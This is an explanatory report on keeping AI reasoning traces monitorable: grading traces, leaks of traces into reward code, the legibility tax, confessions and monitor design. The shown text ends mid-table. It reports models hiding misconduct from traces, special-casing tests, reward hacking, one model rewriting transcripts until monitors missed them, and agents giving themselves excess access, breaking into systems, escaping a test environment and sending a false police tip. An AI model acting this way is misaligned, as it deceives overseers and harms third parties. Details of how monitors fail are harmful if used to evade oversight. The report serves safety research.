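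The overview shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model misbehaves less or reveals less in its trace. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was also less likely to write incriminating information in its trace. Concealment could explain the whole difference only if it roughly halved the chance of a given incident being flagged. That seems unlikely, because monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, but concealment could explain part of the difference.

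Selection could go badly wrong. Of the three models that Zhou and Tao trained with their one-cut monitor, the one with the lowest average score cheated the most. But those models had trained against the monitor, so the result is weak evidence about selection among models whose traces nobody had graded.

Selection puts much more pressure on traces when it happens during training. Guan and colleagues point to deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that includes one round of generating responses, selecting some partly for the content of their traces, and training on those. They warn that the effects could persist through a full run of reinforcement learning. This selection amounts to grading the trace, because its content helps determine whether the model learns from it.

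Selection can also keep traces informative, if developers weigh monitorability when choosing between model versions, as Korbak and colleagues ask. A team could compare versions on tests where it already knows which responses involve misconduct, and prefer the version whose traces reveal that misconduct most reliably. Choosing the version with the fewest worrying traces would instead favour versions that leave misconduct out of their traces, as well as those that behave well.

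### How far the rule protects a trace

A trace can become less honest even when nobody grades it. Leaving the trace out of the reward still removes the most direct incentive to conceal misconduct, and Google's comparison and the two OpenAI runs suggest that this helps considerably. The largest losses of honesty without grading occurred in small models or in models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive.

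But a developer could obey the rule and still reward outputs for looking innocent, penalise long responses and discard every model version with a worrying trace. A more useful rule would cover any use of a trace's content to decide what a model learns. It would also treat rewards for innocent-looking outputs and short responses as risks to measure.

Even that might not be enough. If OpenAI is right that direct pressure on the traces didn't cause Astra's drop in monitorability, no rule about grading can replace testing each new model's monitorability.

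## Whether grading the trace makes the model think better or worse

A developer who leaves the trace out of the reward may miss a chance to improve the model's reasoning, the way teachers help pupils by marking their working as well as their answers. But grading the trace might also make the model write for a reader when it would think better in shorthand.

Keeping a model's trace readable may lower its accuracy or increase the computation it needs to reach the same accuracy. Suppose a model trained only on its answers solves 80% of a set of problems using 1,000 tokens each. A version trained to write readable traces solves 76% with 1,000 tokens and needs 1,500 to reach 80%. Keeping the trace readable therefore lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points at the same token count, or requires 50% more tokens for the same accuracy. If readable traces improve the answers, the model instead gains accuracy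 or needs fewer tokens.

This drawback is easy to miss because a model whose trace is graded can do better than before training but worse than if only its answers had been rewarded.

### Marking each step

A reward based only on the final answer reinforces or discourages every step alike. Suppose a model counts the working days in a month by listing the days, removing the weekends and subtracting every public holiday, including one that fell on a Saturday, which it had already removed. The answer is wrong, so training discourages all three steps, even though the first two were right.

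Process supervision gives feedback on each step instead. The feedback usually comes from a process reward model, which people train to judge steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives one version of the reward for step t as

rₜ = log q(step t is correct | the prompt and the steps so far),

where q is the reward model's estimated probability. If it gives the three steps probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1, their rewards are about −0.05, −0.05 and −2.3, so training can concentrate on the actual mistake.

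Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter model and school mathematics problems. In their version of reinforcement learning, the model wrote up to 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on the ones they selected, either by checking the final answer or by using a reward model that read the working, which amounts to grading the trace. They then asked people to look for mistakes in solutions with the right answer.

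| Starting point | Basis for selection | Right answers with a faulty step | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | Final answer | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Five worked examples | Reward model trained on final answers | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Final answer | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on human marks for steps | 3.8% | 12.9% |

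Selecting solutions by their working reduced the rate of wrong answers by 1 to 3 percentage points. It also more than halved the rate of faulty steps in the model that hadn't learned from human-written solutions, although these rates are imprecise because the human markers often disagreed. Surprisingly, marking individual steps by hand brought no further improvement. The reward model trained only on final answers also learned to judge steps, and its scores matched the human marks for steps better than they matched the final answers it was trained to predict.

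*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2024, first released in 2023) found a much clearer advantage for process supervision on harder mathematics. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human judgements of steps, and their best system solved 78% of a sample of competition problems. They used one fixed model to write all the solutions and did not try to improve it with reinforcement learning. Their result shows that marking steps produces a better judge of solutions. People often cite it as evidence for rewarding steps in training, but the study did not test whether a model graded by that judge would think better.

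### Step rewards in reasoning models

Later attempts to use process reward models as graders have had mixed results. These models learn from imperfect examples, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their flaws without reasoning any better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says such a model will probably learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned scorers on reasoning tasks for this reason, and adds that retraining them takes a lot of compute.

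Another problem is deciding what a good step is. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of many kinds of step reward, including verdicts from a language model and checks on intermediate values. None helped at any of the three model sizes or on either dataset. A reward that seemed plausible for linear algebra was quite different from one that suited logical inference.

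But a broader score for the trace sometimes helps. *TRACE* (2026) added a reward for how well the trace is argued to existing rewards for accuracy and length. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.7% on school mathematics, and from 57.9% to 59.9% on science questions outside the training data. The reward for correct answers still carried a large weight, which probably limited how much the model could gain from style alone.

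Showing a model good traces may be more useful than scoring its own. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) chose eight puzzle-like tasks on which a 3-billion-parameter model's traces had little effect on its answers. When they rewarded only the answers, accuracy levelled off at about 30%. When they first trained the model to imitate a stronger model's clear explanations, without showing it the answers separately, accuracy after reinforcement learning reached about 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. Clear traces accompanied better answers, but the stronger model's explanations also taught methods that the smaller model may not have known.

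### Traces that discuss safety rules

OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. OpenAI gives a model a request and the relevant rules, and the model writes a trace working out how the rules apply. Another model scores the responses. OpenAI then trains on the best ones with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall them. During the reinforcement learning that follows, OpenAI gives the scoring model the output but not the trace.

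When OpenAI introduced the method in December 2024, it reported that the resulting models were harder to trick into giving harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Together, these improvements suggest better judgement rather than more caution. For example, a model that remembers a rule against helping with poisons can use its trace to work out that a question about safe doses of a medicine is allowed.

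This is good evidence that training on selected traces can improve one kind of thinking. It doesn't separate the benefit of selecting traces from the benefit of teaching the rules, and it provides little evidence about mathematics or programming. The method also carries the risk to monitoring that Guan and colleagues described, because it selects traces for their content.

### The legibility tax

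The main evidence that training for readability worsens performance comes from prover-verifier games. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large OpenAI model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. In some attempts, they told the prover to be helpful and rewarded correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In others, they told it to be sneaky and rewarded wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

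For comparison, a prover trained only to get the right answer became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to check as they were at the start. Its accuracy improved, but remained below that of the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the gap was large, with accuracy of about 60% for the checkable prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

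In these experiments, the solution was both the model's working and the text that people checked, so the model couldn't think in shorthand and then write a tidy explanation. Kim and Lee tested separating these steps, using a 7-billion-parameter model. A solver trained only for correctness reached 57.0% accuracy, while a model trained in the ordinary game reached 22.3%. When a second model rewrote the solver's work for the verifier, accuracy was 56.9%. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore seems to come from using one text for both purposes, though Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

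In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) graded traces by whether other models could follow them. They cut each trace short at three points, had three models finish it, and rewarded the original model whenever the others reached its answer, right or wrong. They also tested whether the model disclosed a hint's influence. The averages below are for Qwen3-14B on four sets of reasoning problems.

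| Training | Accuracy | Changed answers for which the model cited the hint |
|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% |
| Reward for traces others can follow | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| One reward combining both | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| Reward for traces, then separate training on answers | 53.0% | 68.4% |

Rewarding followable traces lowered accuracy by about 6 points compared with rewarding correct answers alone. A model trained on the sum of the two rewards did worse than the original model on both measures. Training for the two separately lowered accuracy by only 1 point and kept most of the gain in candour. The loss in accuracy therefore depended heavily on how the researchers combined the two goals.

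### Whether some cost is unavoidable

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, offer a proof that limiting how far a model's language can drift also limits the reward it can earn. They define drift as

LD(π) = E[ KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)) ].

P is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for prompt x, and π is the model's distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly π matches P. It grows without limit as the model's probability of producing something people do write approaches zero. To earn the highest possible reward, a model must always give the answer most likely to be correct and never any other, so its drift from P must go to infinity.

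Drift in this sense can rise without making a trace harder to read. Suppose that people give a sound argument and the right answer 60% of the time, and a faulty argument and a wrong answer the rest of the time. A model that gives the same sound argument 90% of the time has a drift of 0.31. At 99% its drift is 1.18, and at 99.9% it is 2.09. The drift rises because the model gives the faulty argument less often, but everything it writes is still something a person might have written.

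Sullivan and Koller argue that on problems people can't solve, a model would have to write unfamiliar reasoning or give old words new meanings. That is plausible, but new reasoning can still be readable, as new mathematical proofs usually are. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish how much drift a useful level of accuracy requires, and they haven't tested it experimentally.

Their experiments with three small models instead tested whether rewarding answers produces less readable traces than imitating human solutions does. It did for Llama and Gemma, and those two models were also less accurate after training on rewards (23% and 12%) than after imitation (32% and 24%). Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, was more accurate with rewards, and its traces were about equally readable either way.

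Comparisons between finished models show only a weak conflict between accuracy and readability. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave partial traces from 12 open models to weaker models and measured how often the weaker models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and ranked 11th for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate and ranked first. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show how making any one of them more readable would affect its accuracy.

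Some rewards for readability seem to reduce performance very little. When DeepSeek-AI tested its reward for keeping to one language on a 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Yu and colleagues tested two rewards, one for traces from which another model could work out the answer and one for traces that affected the model's own answer. Both improved the traces, and accuracy was about the same as with training on answers alone.

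### Paying with computation

A developer can also make monitoring easier by having a smaller model think for longer. Matching a larger model this way takes extra computation, which Guan and colleagues call the monitorability tax.

The computation needed to write a trace is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens. If a model a quarter of the size needs six times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy, it uses about 1.5 times as much computation. The user may also wait longer, because a model writes its tokens one after another.

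This method involves no grading, so it doesn't reward concealment. It works only where longer thinking can make up for a smaller model. If the smaller model can't solve a problem no matter how long it thinks, the developer would have to give up accuracy as well.

### When pleasing the evaluator also solves the problem

Grading a trace does the least harm when the features that earn a good grade also help the model solve the problem, as with the rewards that Kaufmann and colleagues call aligned. This condition resembles that of complementary actions in Arya and colleagues' accounting model.

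Suppose half of a model's traces set out their steps clearly, and those traces lead to the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. The model's overall accuracy is 50%. If grading raises the share of clear traces to 80% and nothing else changes, accuracy rises to 56%. If the two success rates were swapped, the same grading would lower accuracy to 44%.

More generally, suppose training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(λg), where g is the trace's grade and λ is the weight on it. For a small λ, the change in accuracy is approximately

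λ · Cov(S, g),

where S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The covariance is positive if correct answers tend to follow traces with better grades.

The covariance between a trace's grade and the correctness of its answer can change during training. At first, a clear step is usually sound. Once the model has learned to write steps that merely look sound, a high grade no longer predicts a correct answer. DeepSeek-AI saw a similar change with a learned helpfulness reward that scored only the final response. The reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

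The length of training may explain why grading the trace helped Uesato and colleagues but DeepSeek-AI decided against it. Uesato and colleagues selected solutions over at most five rounds, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, which would have given it far more opportunity to exploit a flawed grader. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this is only a likely explanation.

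### Missing evidence on leading models

Most of the recent training experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Uesato et al. and Kirchner et al. used larger ones, but on school mathematics that current models solve easily. A small model may gain from being shown how to set out its steps, while a leading model can already do so and may lose more from being required to. But a more capable model might instead lose less, if it can more easily write clearly while solving the problem.

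Developers' secrecy makes this hard to settle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says OpenAI is believed to have used process reward models for o1 and o3, but this is inferred from OpenAI's published research, because the company hasn't disclosed how it trained them. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because outsiders can see only summaries of their traces.

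None of these experiments measured how much grading the traces lowers a current leading model's accuracy. To measure this, a developer would have to train two copies of the model with the same data and computation, grade the traces of only one, and compare their accuracy on hard problems at several trace lengths.

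## Ways to keep thinking and evaluation apart

A developer who wants a trace to be useful for both thinking and oversight can try to shield it from evaluation. The developer can withhold the trace from the reward code or have a different model write the answer. The developer can also show users a summary, ask the model for a separate account afterward, or respond to misconduct by fixing the task. These methods protect the trace from different pressures, so a developer may need several.

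### Reward code that can't see the trace

The simplest design removes the trace from each response before the reward code runs. In the working-days task, the reward code would receive only the function and run the tests on it. Two responses with identical functions would earn the same reward, even if the trace of one contained a plan to special-case the tests.

OpenAI compares the resulting trace to private thought. Reinforcement learning teaches the model that it can think whatever it wants there without punishment. The comparison is slightly misleading because monitors can still read the trace.

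A company could tell its engineers not to grade traces, but they would often be tempted to. In the experiments by Baker and colleagues and by Anwar and colleagues, grading at first made the models cheat less, so an engineer who saw only the early results would have a good reason to break the rule.

In Arya and colleagues' model, an owner who couldn't credibly promise not to help the manager did better without the demand report. A developer can similarly commit to not using the trace in rewards by keeping it out of the reward code. The developer gives up less than the owner did, since engineers and monitors can still use the trace for other decisions. But the commitment lasts only while no piece of reward code receives the trace, and a large training run has many such pieces.

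### Leaks and how to find them

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that a technical error gave reward code access to reasoning traces in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score responses by how much people would like them. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

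Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other cases. A separate error let graders see the traces in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw the traces of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to prevent it. Anthropic and METR, an independent evaluator, later cleared up the confusion.

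OpenAI found its own leak by running an automated detector it had built for trace grading on past training. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's findings before publication, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood suspects that Anthropic had many teams building training tasks and nobody responsible for checking all the tasks. Redwood suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. This check is more likely to catch a large leak than a small one.

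| Share of samples exposed | Chance that 100 random samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the smaller Opus 4.6 leak) | 1% | About 30,000 |

Random sampling would almost certainly have caught the largest leak if the person reading the samples knew what to look for. For small leaks, Redwood suggests checking the end of training more closely, because exposure there may influence the finished model more.

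Redwood also proposes a test that a developer can automate. The developer changes the trace, leaves the rest of the response alone and runs the reward code again. If the code is blind, then

R(x, z, o) = R(x, z′, o)

for every prompt x, output o and pair of traces z and z′. The test can reveal leaks that a person reading the code might miss. For instance, a penalty on a response's total length would fail it if the total included the trace, even though no grader had read a word.

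The test is harder when the grader is a language model, because it can give different scores to the same text. Suppose a grader's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and seeing the trace shifts them by 0.1 points on average. The developer would need about 800 pairs of scores for the shift to reach two standard errors.

Redwood estimates that noticing the larger Anthropic leak should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable check before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Both take little work compared with trying to find out afterward what a leak did.

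### What a leak does to a model

OpenAI concluded that its leak was unlikely to have done much harm. Its graders gave similar scores with and without the traces, agreeing about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts. The overall monitorability score also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It didn't change when OpenAI repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant.

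Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the leak had caused. The remaining concern was about effects too small or too rare for these measurements to detect. For example, if the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, they would make up about 15 in every million attempts in the whole run. Training might teach the model to leave out such remarks without changing its average monitorability score.

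Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the leak had suppressed remarks of this kind. Suppression would matter even if the traces still revealed harmful actions, because developers would have lost early evidence of the model's goals.

Published experiments can't easily settle the question, because leading developers train on a much larger scale. Redwood guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If seeing the trace changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, the leak would have influenced the reward for up to 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI ran experiments with more affected samples than any of its released models had, and the trace properties it measured didn't change. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, but thought rare admissions of bad intentions might respond differently.

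Anthropic is uncertain how much its 8% leak affected Mythos Preview. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long traces, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The leak could have contributed, but so could greater capability. In a more reassuring second test, replacing the model's traces with paraphrases didn't harm its performance on mathematics problems, so it wasn't relying on a private code there.

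### What blindness lets through

Even when the reward code can't see the trace, rewards on outputs can still affect it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning in their traces than OpenAI's do, but doesn't think the leaks are the main reason. He points out that Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between the trace and the output, and sometimes do their thinking in the output, where rewards apply. Habits learned in the output could easily carry over to the trace.

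Models can also inherit habits from older models. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned to imitate transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic acknowledges that this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their traces. Filters that could read the traces also helped select some of the transcripts.

The damage from a leak can therefore outlast the model in which it occurred. OpenAI found that even without a leak, training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their traces contain. A developer who wants to protect traces has to check both where the training examples came from and what the reward code receives.

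### Separate models for the trace and the answer

In a design called mind and face, one model, the mind, writes the reasoning trace, and another, the face, reads it and writes the answer to the user. The two can start as identical copies, but changing the face's weights no longer changes the mind's.

Drori and colleagues proposed a remedy for each of the two paths through which rewards on outputs affect traces. Using two models blocks the path through shared weights, and applying rewards for an output's appearance only to the output blocks the path through reinforcement.

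| | One reward updates the trace and the output | Appearance reward updates only the output |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Both paths open | Path through shared weights open |
| Two models | Path through reinforcement open | Both paths blocked |

In the earlier spillover example, traces that omitted the plan to special-case had an advantage because innocent-looking explanations followed them more often. With both remedies in place, only the test results would affect the mind's training. All 16 responses pass the tests, so every trace would have an advantage of zero and training wouldn't favour traces that omit the plan. The face could still learn to write misleading explanations, but an overseer would still have access to the trace.

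Drori and colleagues found that their remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. Kim and Lee separated solving from explaining and also preserved almost all of the solver's accuracy. But their model had 7 billion parameters, so their result is weak evidence about leading models.

The mind is still rewarded for correct answers, so training can still shorten its traces or make them cryptic. The face can also do its own reasoning. If it were as capable without a trace as GPT-6 Astra, it could depart from the mind's plan in ways the trace wouldn't reveal. Using a smaller model as the face would reduce this risk, but might make the answers worse.

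For an agent, the boundary between thinking and answering is less clear. It may write a note to itself, run a command, read the result and send a message to another agent, thousands of times. The developer has to decide which model writes each piece. If the face model writes the messages in which agents plan their work together, some of the thinking happens in text that developers have reasons to grade.

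The design also requires memory for two sets of weights. Only one model runs for each new token, but the face must process the prompt and the whole trace before it can start answering.

### Summaries for users

Showing users a summary instead of the raw trace reduces the pressure on a developer to make the trace polite, tidy and harmless. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it argued that monitoring would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered. OpenAI therefore didn't want to train the traces to follow its policies or please users, but it also didn't want to show users the untrained traces. It gave competitive advantage as another reason for hiding them.

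A summary protects the trace only if ratings of the summary stay out of the model's reward. If users rate a reply after reading a summary of its trace, and the developer trains the model on those ratings, traces that lead to pleasing summaries get higher rewards. The users are therefore grading the traces indirectly. The leak test would detect this if the developer wrote a new summary for each altered trace. The developer can still use the ratings to improve a separate model that writes the summaries.

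This protection makes oversight harder for outsiders. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, argues that showing only a sanitised summary affects whether the people who depend on a model can interpret it and whether external auditors can evaluate it after release.

Information theory gives a limit on what those auditors can learn. If a program writes the summary S using only the prompt X and the trace Z, then for any property Y of the output,

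I(Y; S | X) ≤ I(Y; Z | X).

A summary can make a trace easier to follow, but it can't add information about whether the model cheated. Suppose a model mentions 80% of its shortcuts in its traces, and the summariser keeps half of those mentions. A developer who reads the full traces can find 80% of the shortcuts, while an outside auditor who sees only the summaries can find 40%. The loss could be greater for misconduct than for other subjects if the developer instructs the summariser to leave out harmful or embarrassing material.

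This already limits outside research, including the studies by Duzan and Stickland and by Roytburg and colleagues. Developers could give auditors the raw traces in confidence. That would preserve most of the benefit of hiding them from users, because an auditor's reading needn't affect the reward.

### Confessions

A developer can also leave the trace alone and ask the model afterward what it did. In December 2025, OpenAI proposed training models to write "confessions." After the model answers, it is asked for a full account of how well it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the original answer.

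If a model special-cases the working-days tests, it still earns the usual reward for passing them. It can then earn a second reward by reporting that the function works for only five pairs of dates. The report doesn't reduce the first reward, which removes the usual incentive to hide the special-casing.

Suppose a judge accepts a true confession with probability a and misses a false denial with probability m. Confessing earns more whenever

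a > m.

A judge that accepts 90% of true confessions and misses 70% of false denials still makes honesty the better strategy. A fairly weak judge can be enough because confessions are easy to check once the model has pointed out the five stored answers. But if the judge misses 95% of false denials, lying earns more reward, and training will teach the model to deny its shortcuts.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to confess, then tested it in unfamiliar situations involving made-up facts, disobeyed instructions, reward hacking and scheming. When the model lied in its answer or left out a failing, it often admitted this in its confession. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, so the model probably had much of this candour already.

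Guan and colleagues found a related benefit without a special reward. Monitorability improved when they asked models follow-up questions and gave the monitor the traces that the models wrote while answering. This may be because a direct question prompts the model to write about things it didn't need to mention while working.

The reward for a confession gives the model no reason to hide misconduct in its original trace, as long as training applies that reward only to the confession. If the reward also reinforced the earlier trace, training would favour traces that led to confessions the judge scored highly.

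The method doesn't discourage misconduct. A model that special-cases and confesses gets as much reward as one that solves the problem and accurately reports that it did, so the developer still has to use the confession to correct the behavior. A confession also can't reveal influences the model can't detect, such as a passing remark in a prompt that may have changed its choice of airline.

A model that understands its situation might also see confessing as a risk, even if confessing never lowers its reward. If developers retrain or discard models that confess to serious misconduct, a model that wants to avoid this has a reason to lie. Pilots' willingness to report mistakes to NASA similarly depends on what the FAA does with the reports. Evidence that models admit to ordinary reward hacking therefore doesn't show that they would admit to a plan they cared about.

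### Repairing the task

When a monitor finds a shortcut, engineers can remove it without penalising the trace. In the earlier group of 16 responses to the working-days task, penalising the response that openly planned to special-case meant that training reinforced the one that hid its plan more strongly. If engineers instead add tests for other dates, both special-cased responses fail. Their advantage falls to about −0.4, and the advantage of the two genuine solutions rises to about +2.6.

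Repairing a flaw therefore removes the reward for every use of a shortcut that exploits it, including uses the monitor missed. OpenAI reports that, while training a coding agent, its researchers noticed two reward hacks that affected nearly all the training environments. Repairing flaws this widespread could have a large effect, and a few candid traces can be enough to identify one.

Anthropic says it doesn't train directly against its training monitors, its alignment audits or the monitors it uses after release. When any of these reveals a reward hack, the company looks for the cause, such as a faulty reward signal, and fixes that. For subtler problems, it tries to keep the evidence of the problem separate from the training meant to fix it. Engineers build a small test that recreates the problem and use it to compare possible fixes. They then train on a different kind of data and keep the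 original monitors out of the process, so that the monitors can still be used as an independent check.

Some problems need new training tasks as well as repairs. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes gave themselves more access than they should have or destroyed things to get around obstacles. Anthropic added tasks that penalised such actions and gave no reward for finishing the work, so a model gained nothing by covertly misbehaving to get past an obstacle. In some of these tasks, the misconduct had already happened when the model took over, and the model had to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse.

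This approach takes patience. Anthropic's fixes for blackmail by agents took several months, and it has deliberately not tried to change whistleblowing by its models because it hasn't studied the cause closely enough.

The approach also depends on how well the monitor works. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on realistic reward hacks, the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough for them to count as severe problems. The misses included models that did only the graded part of a task and a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

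Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught. After a single rewrite, none of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% fell below it. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because Anthropic doesn't train its models against the monitor. That is reasonable, but it also shows how much the monitor's reliability depends on Anthropic keeping to that rule.

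Repeated repairs still put some selection pressure on the model. Redwood Research warns that selecting against the reward hacking that developers observe may favour misbehaviour that is harder to notice. Suppose 100 tasks contain flaws and the monitor finds 90. After engineers repair those, the monitor finds nothing, but the model can still cheat on the other ten. Reward hacking has fallen by 90%, but developers can't tell from the monitor's results whether ten flaws remain or none.

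Finding the failures that a trace monitor misses requires evidence from a source other than that monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system. Probes read the model's activations, another model reviews the model's work, and automated investigators follow up before people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. Such checks can provide the missing evidence, but they also have to stay out of the reward, or the same problem will return.

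### Holding a developer to the rule

So far, outsiders mostly have to take developers' word that they follow the rule against grading traces. Anthropic's leaks show that a company can break its own rule without knowing it. It is encouraging that Anthropic was willing to publish them, but outsiders can't count the leaks that a company misses or chooses not to disclose.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument about risk backed by evidence, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on a framework. A useful safety case for traces would include the results of leak tests and the origin of the training examples.

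Outside reviewers can make such statements more credible. When Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's account of its leak, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. But Redwood judged that the published evidence still wouldn't convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected it to look good. OpenAI treats the amount of computation it uses for reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive, and that figure is crucial for judging how much a small leak could matter. A reviewer with confidential access could use the figure without publishing it.

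Governments have started to take an interest, but mostly in standards and reporting. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI offers to help developers establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but doesn't seek to impose requirements.

The EU has a stronger tool. According to Constantin, its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to send the European AI Office the monitorability reports that Korbak and colleagues asked for. With these reports, a regulator could compare one release with the next and ask why a score had fallen. But signing the code is voluntary, and a company that signs could report monitorability and still grade traces. A company that never graded them might also have to report a decline.

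Reports from developers have another weakness. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists trace monitorability among the ways to verify how companies run their models, but finds that how ready these methods are for use depends on the company cooperating. A second rater judged trace monitoring less ready for use than Ansari did.

Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds*, a November article in the legal publication Lawfare, that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that making models more capable must not make them harder to scrutinise. They point to a series of incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini escaped from a test environment and hacked several companies. Winter advised the European AI Office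 on the code of practice, according to LawAI, the legal institute he directs.

The incidents show why the accountability argument matters in practice. After an agent breaks into a computer system, its logged actions may show what it did but not why. Investigators relied heavily on the agents' traces to study the attack on Hugging Face. If a developer had trained those agents to leave their aims out of their traces, it would have been harder to tell whether the attack was deliberate or a clumsy attempt to finish a task, and so harder to decide what the developer should have foreseen.

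Investigators can't use even informative traces unless someone keeps them. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must preserve. If developers had to retain the traces and the inputs to the reward code, investigators could reconstruct an incident from the traces, and an auditor could rerun the reward code with altered traces to check whether the developer had graded the traces.

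## Training a trace to be informative without grading it for misconduct

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* showed that rewarding only a model's outputs can still make its traces less candid. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should therefore train traces to be informative, just as they train models to behave well.

One proposal adds a separate stage of reinforcement learning after the usual training. This stage rewards a trace for making the model's own output easier to predict. It uses no reward for correct answers, no monitor and no examples labelled as misconduct.

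### How the reward works

For each prompt x, the model writes a group of n responses, each with a trace zᵢ and an output oᵢ. The training code then calculates how probable each output would have been after each of the n traces. The reward for trace i is

rᵢ = (1 / |oᵢ|) · [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ].

Here π is the probability the model assigns to an output, and |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. The difference between the logarithms is Anwar and colleagues' earlier estimate of the mutual information between trace and output. Dividing by length keeps the model from increasing its reward by writing longer outputs.

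Suppose the model writes four responses to the working-days task and can produce only two functions, a genuine one and a special-cased one of the same length. The rewards below use natural logarithms and leave out the division by length.

| Trace | Function written | Probability after its own trace | Average probability after all four traces | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to count the days | Genuine | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
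| Plans to store the five answers | Special-cased | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
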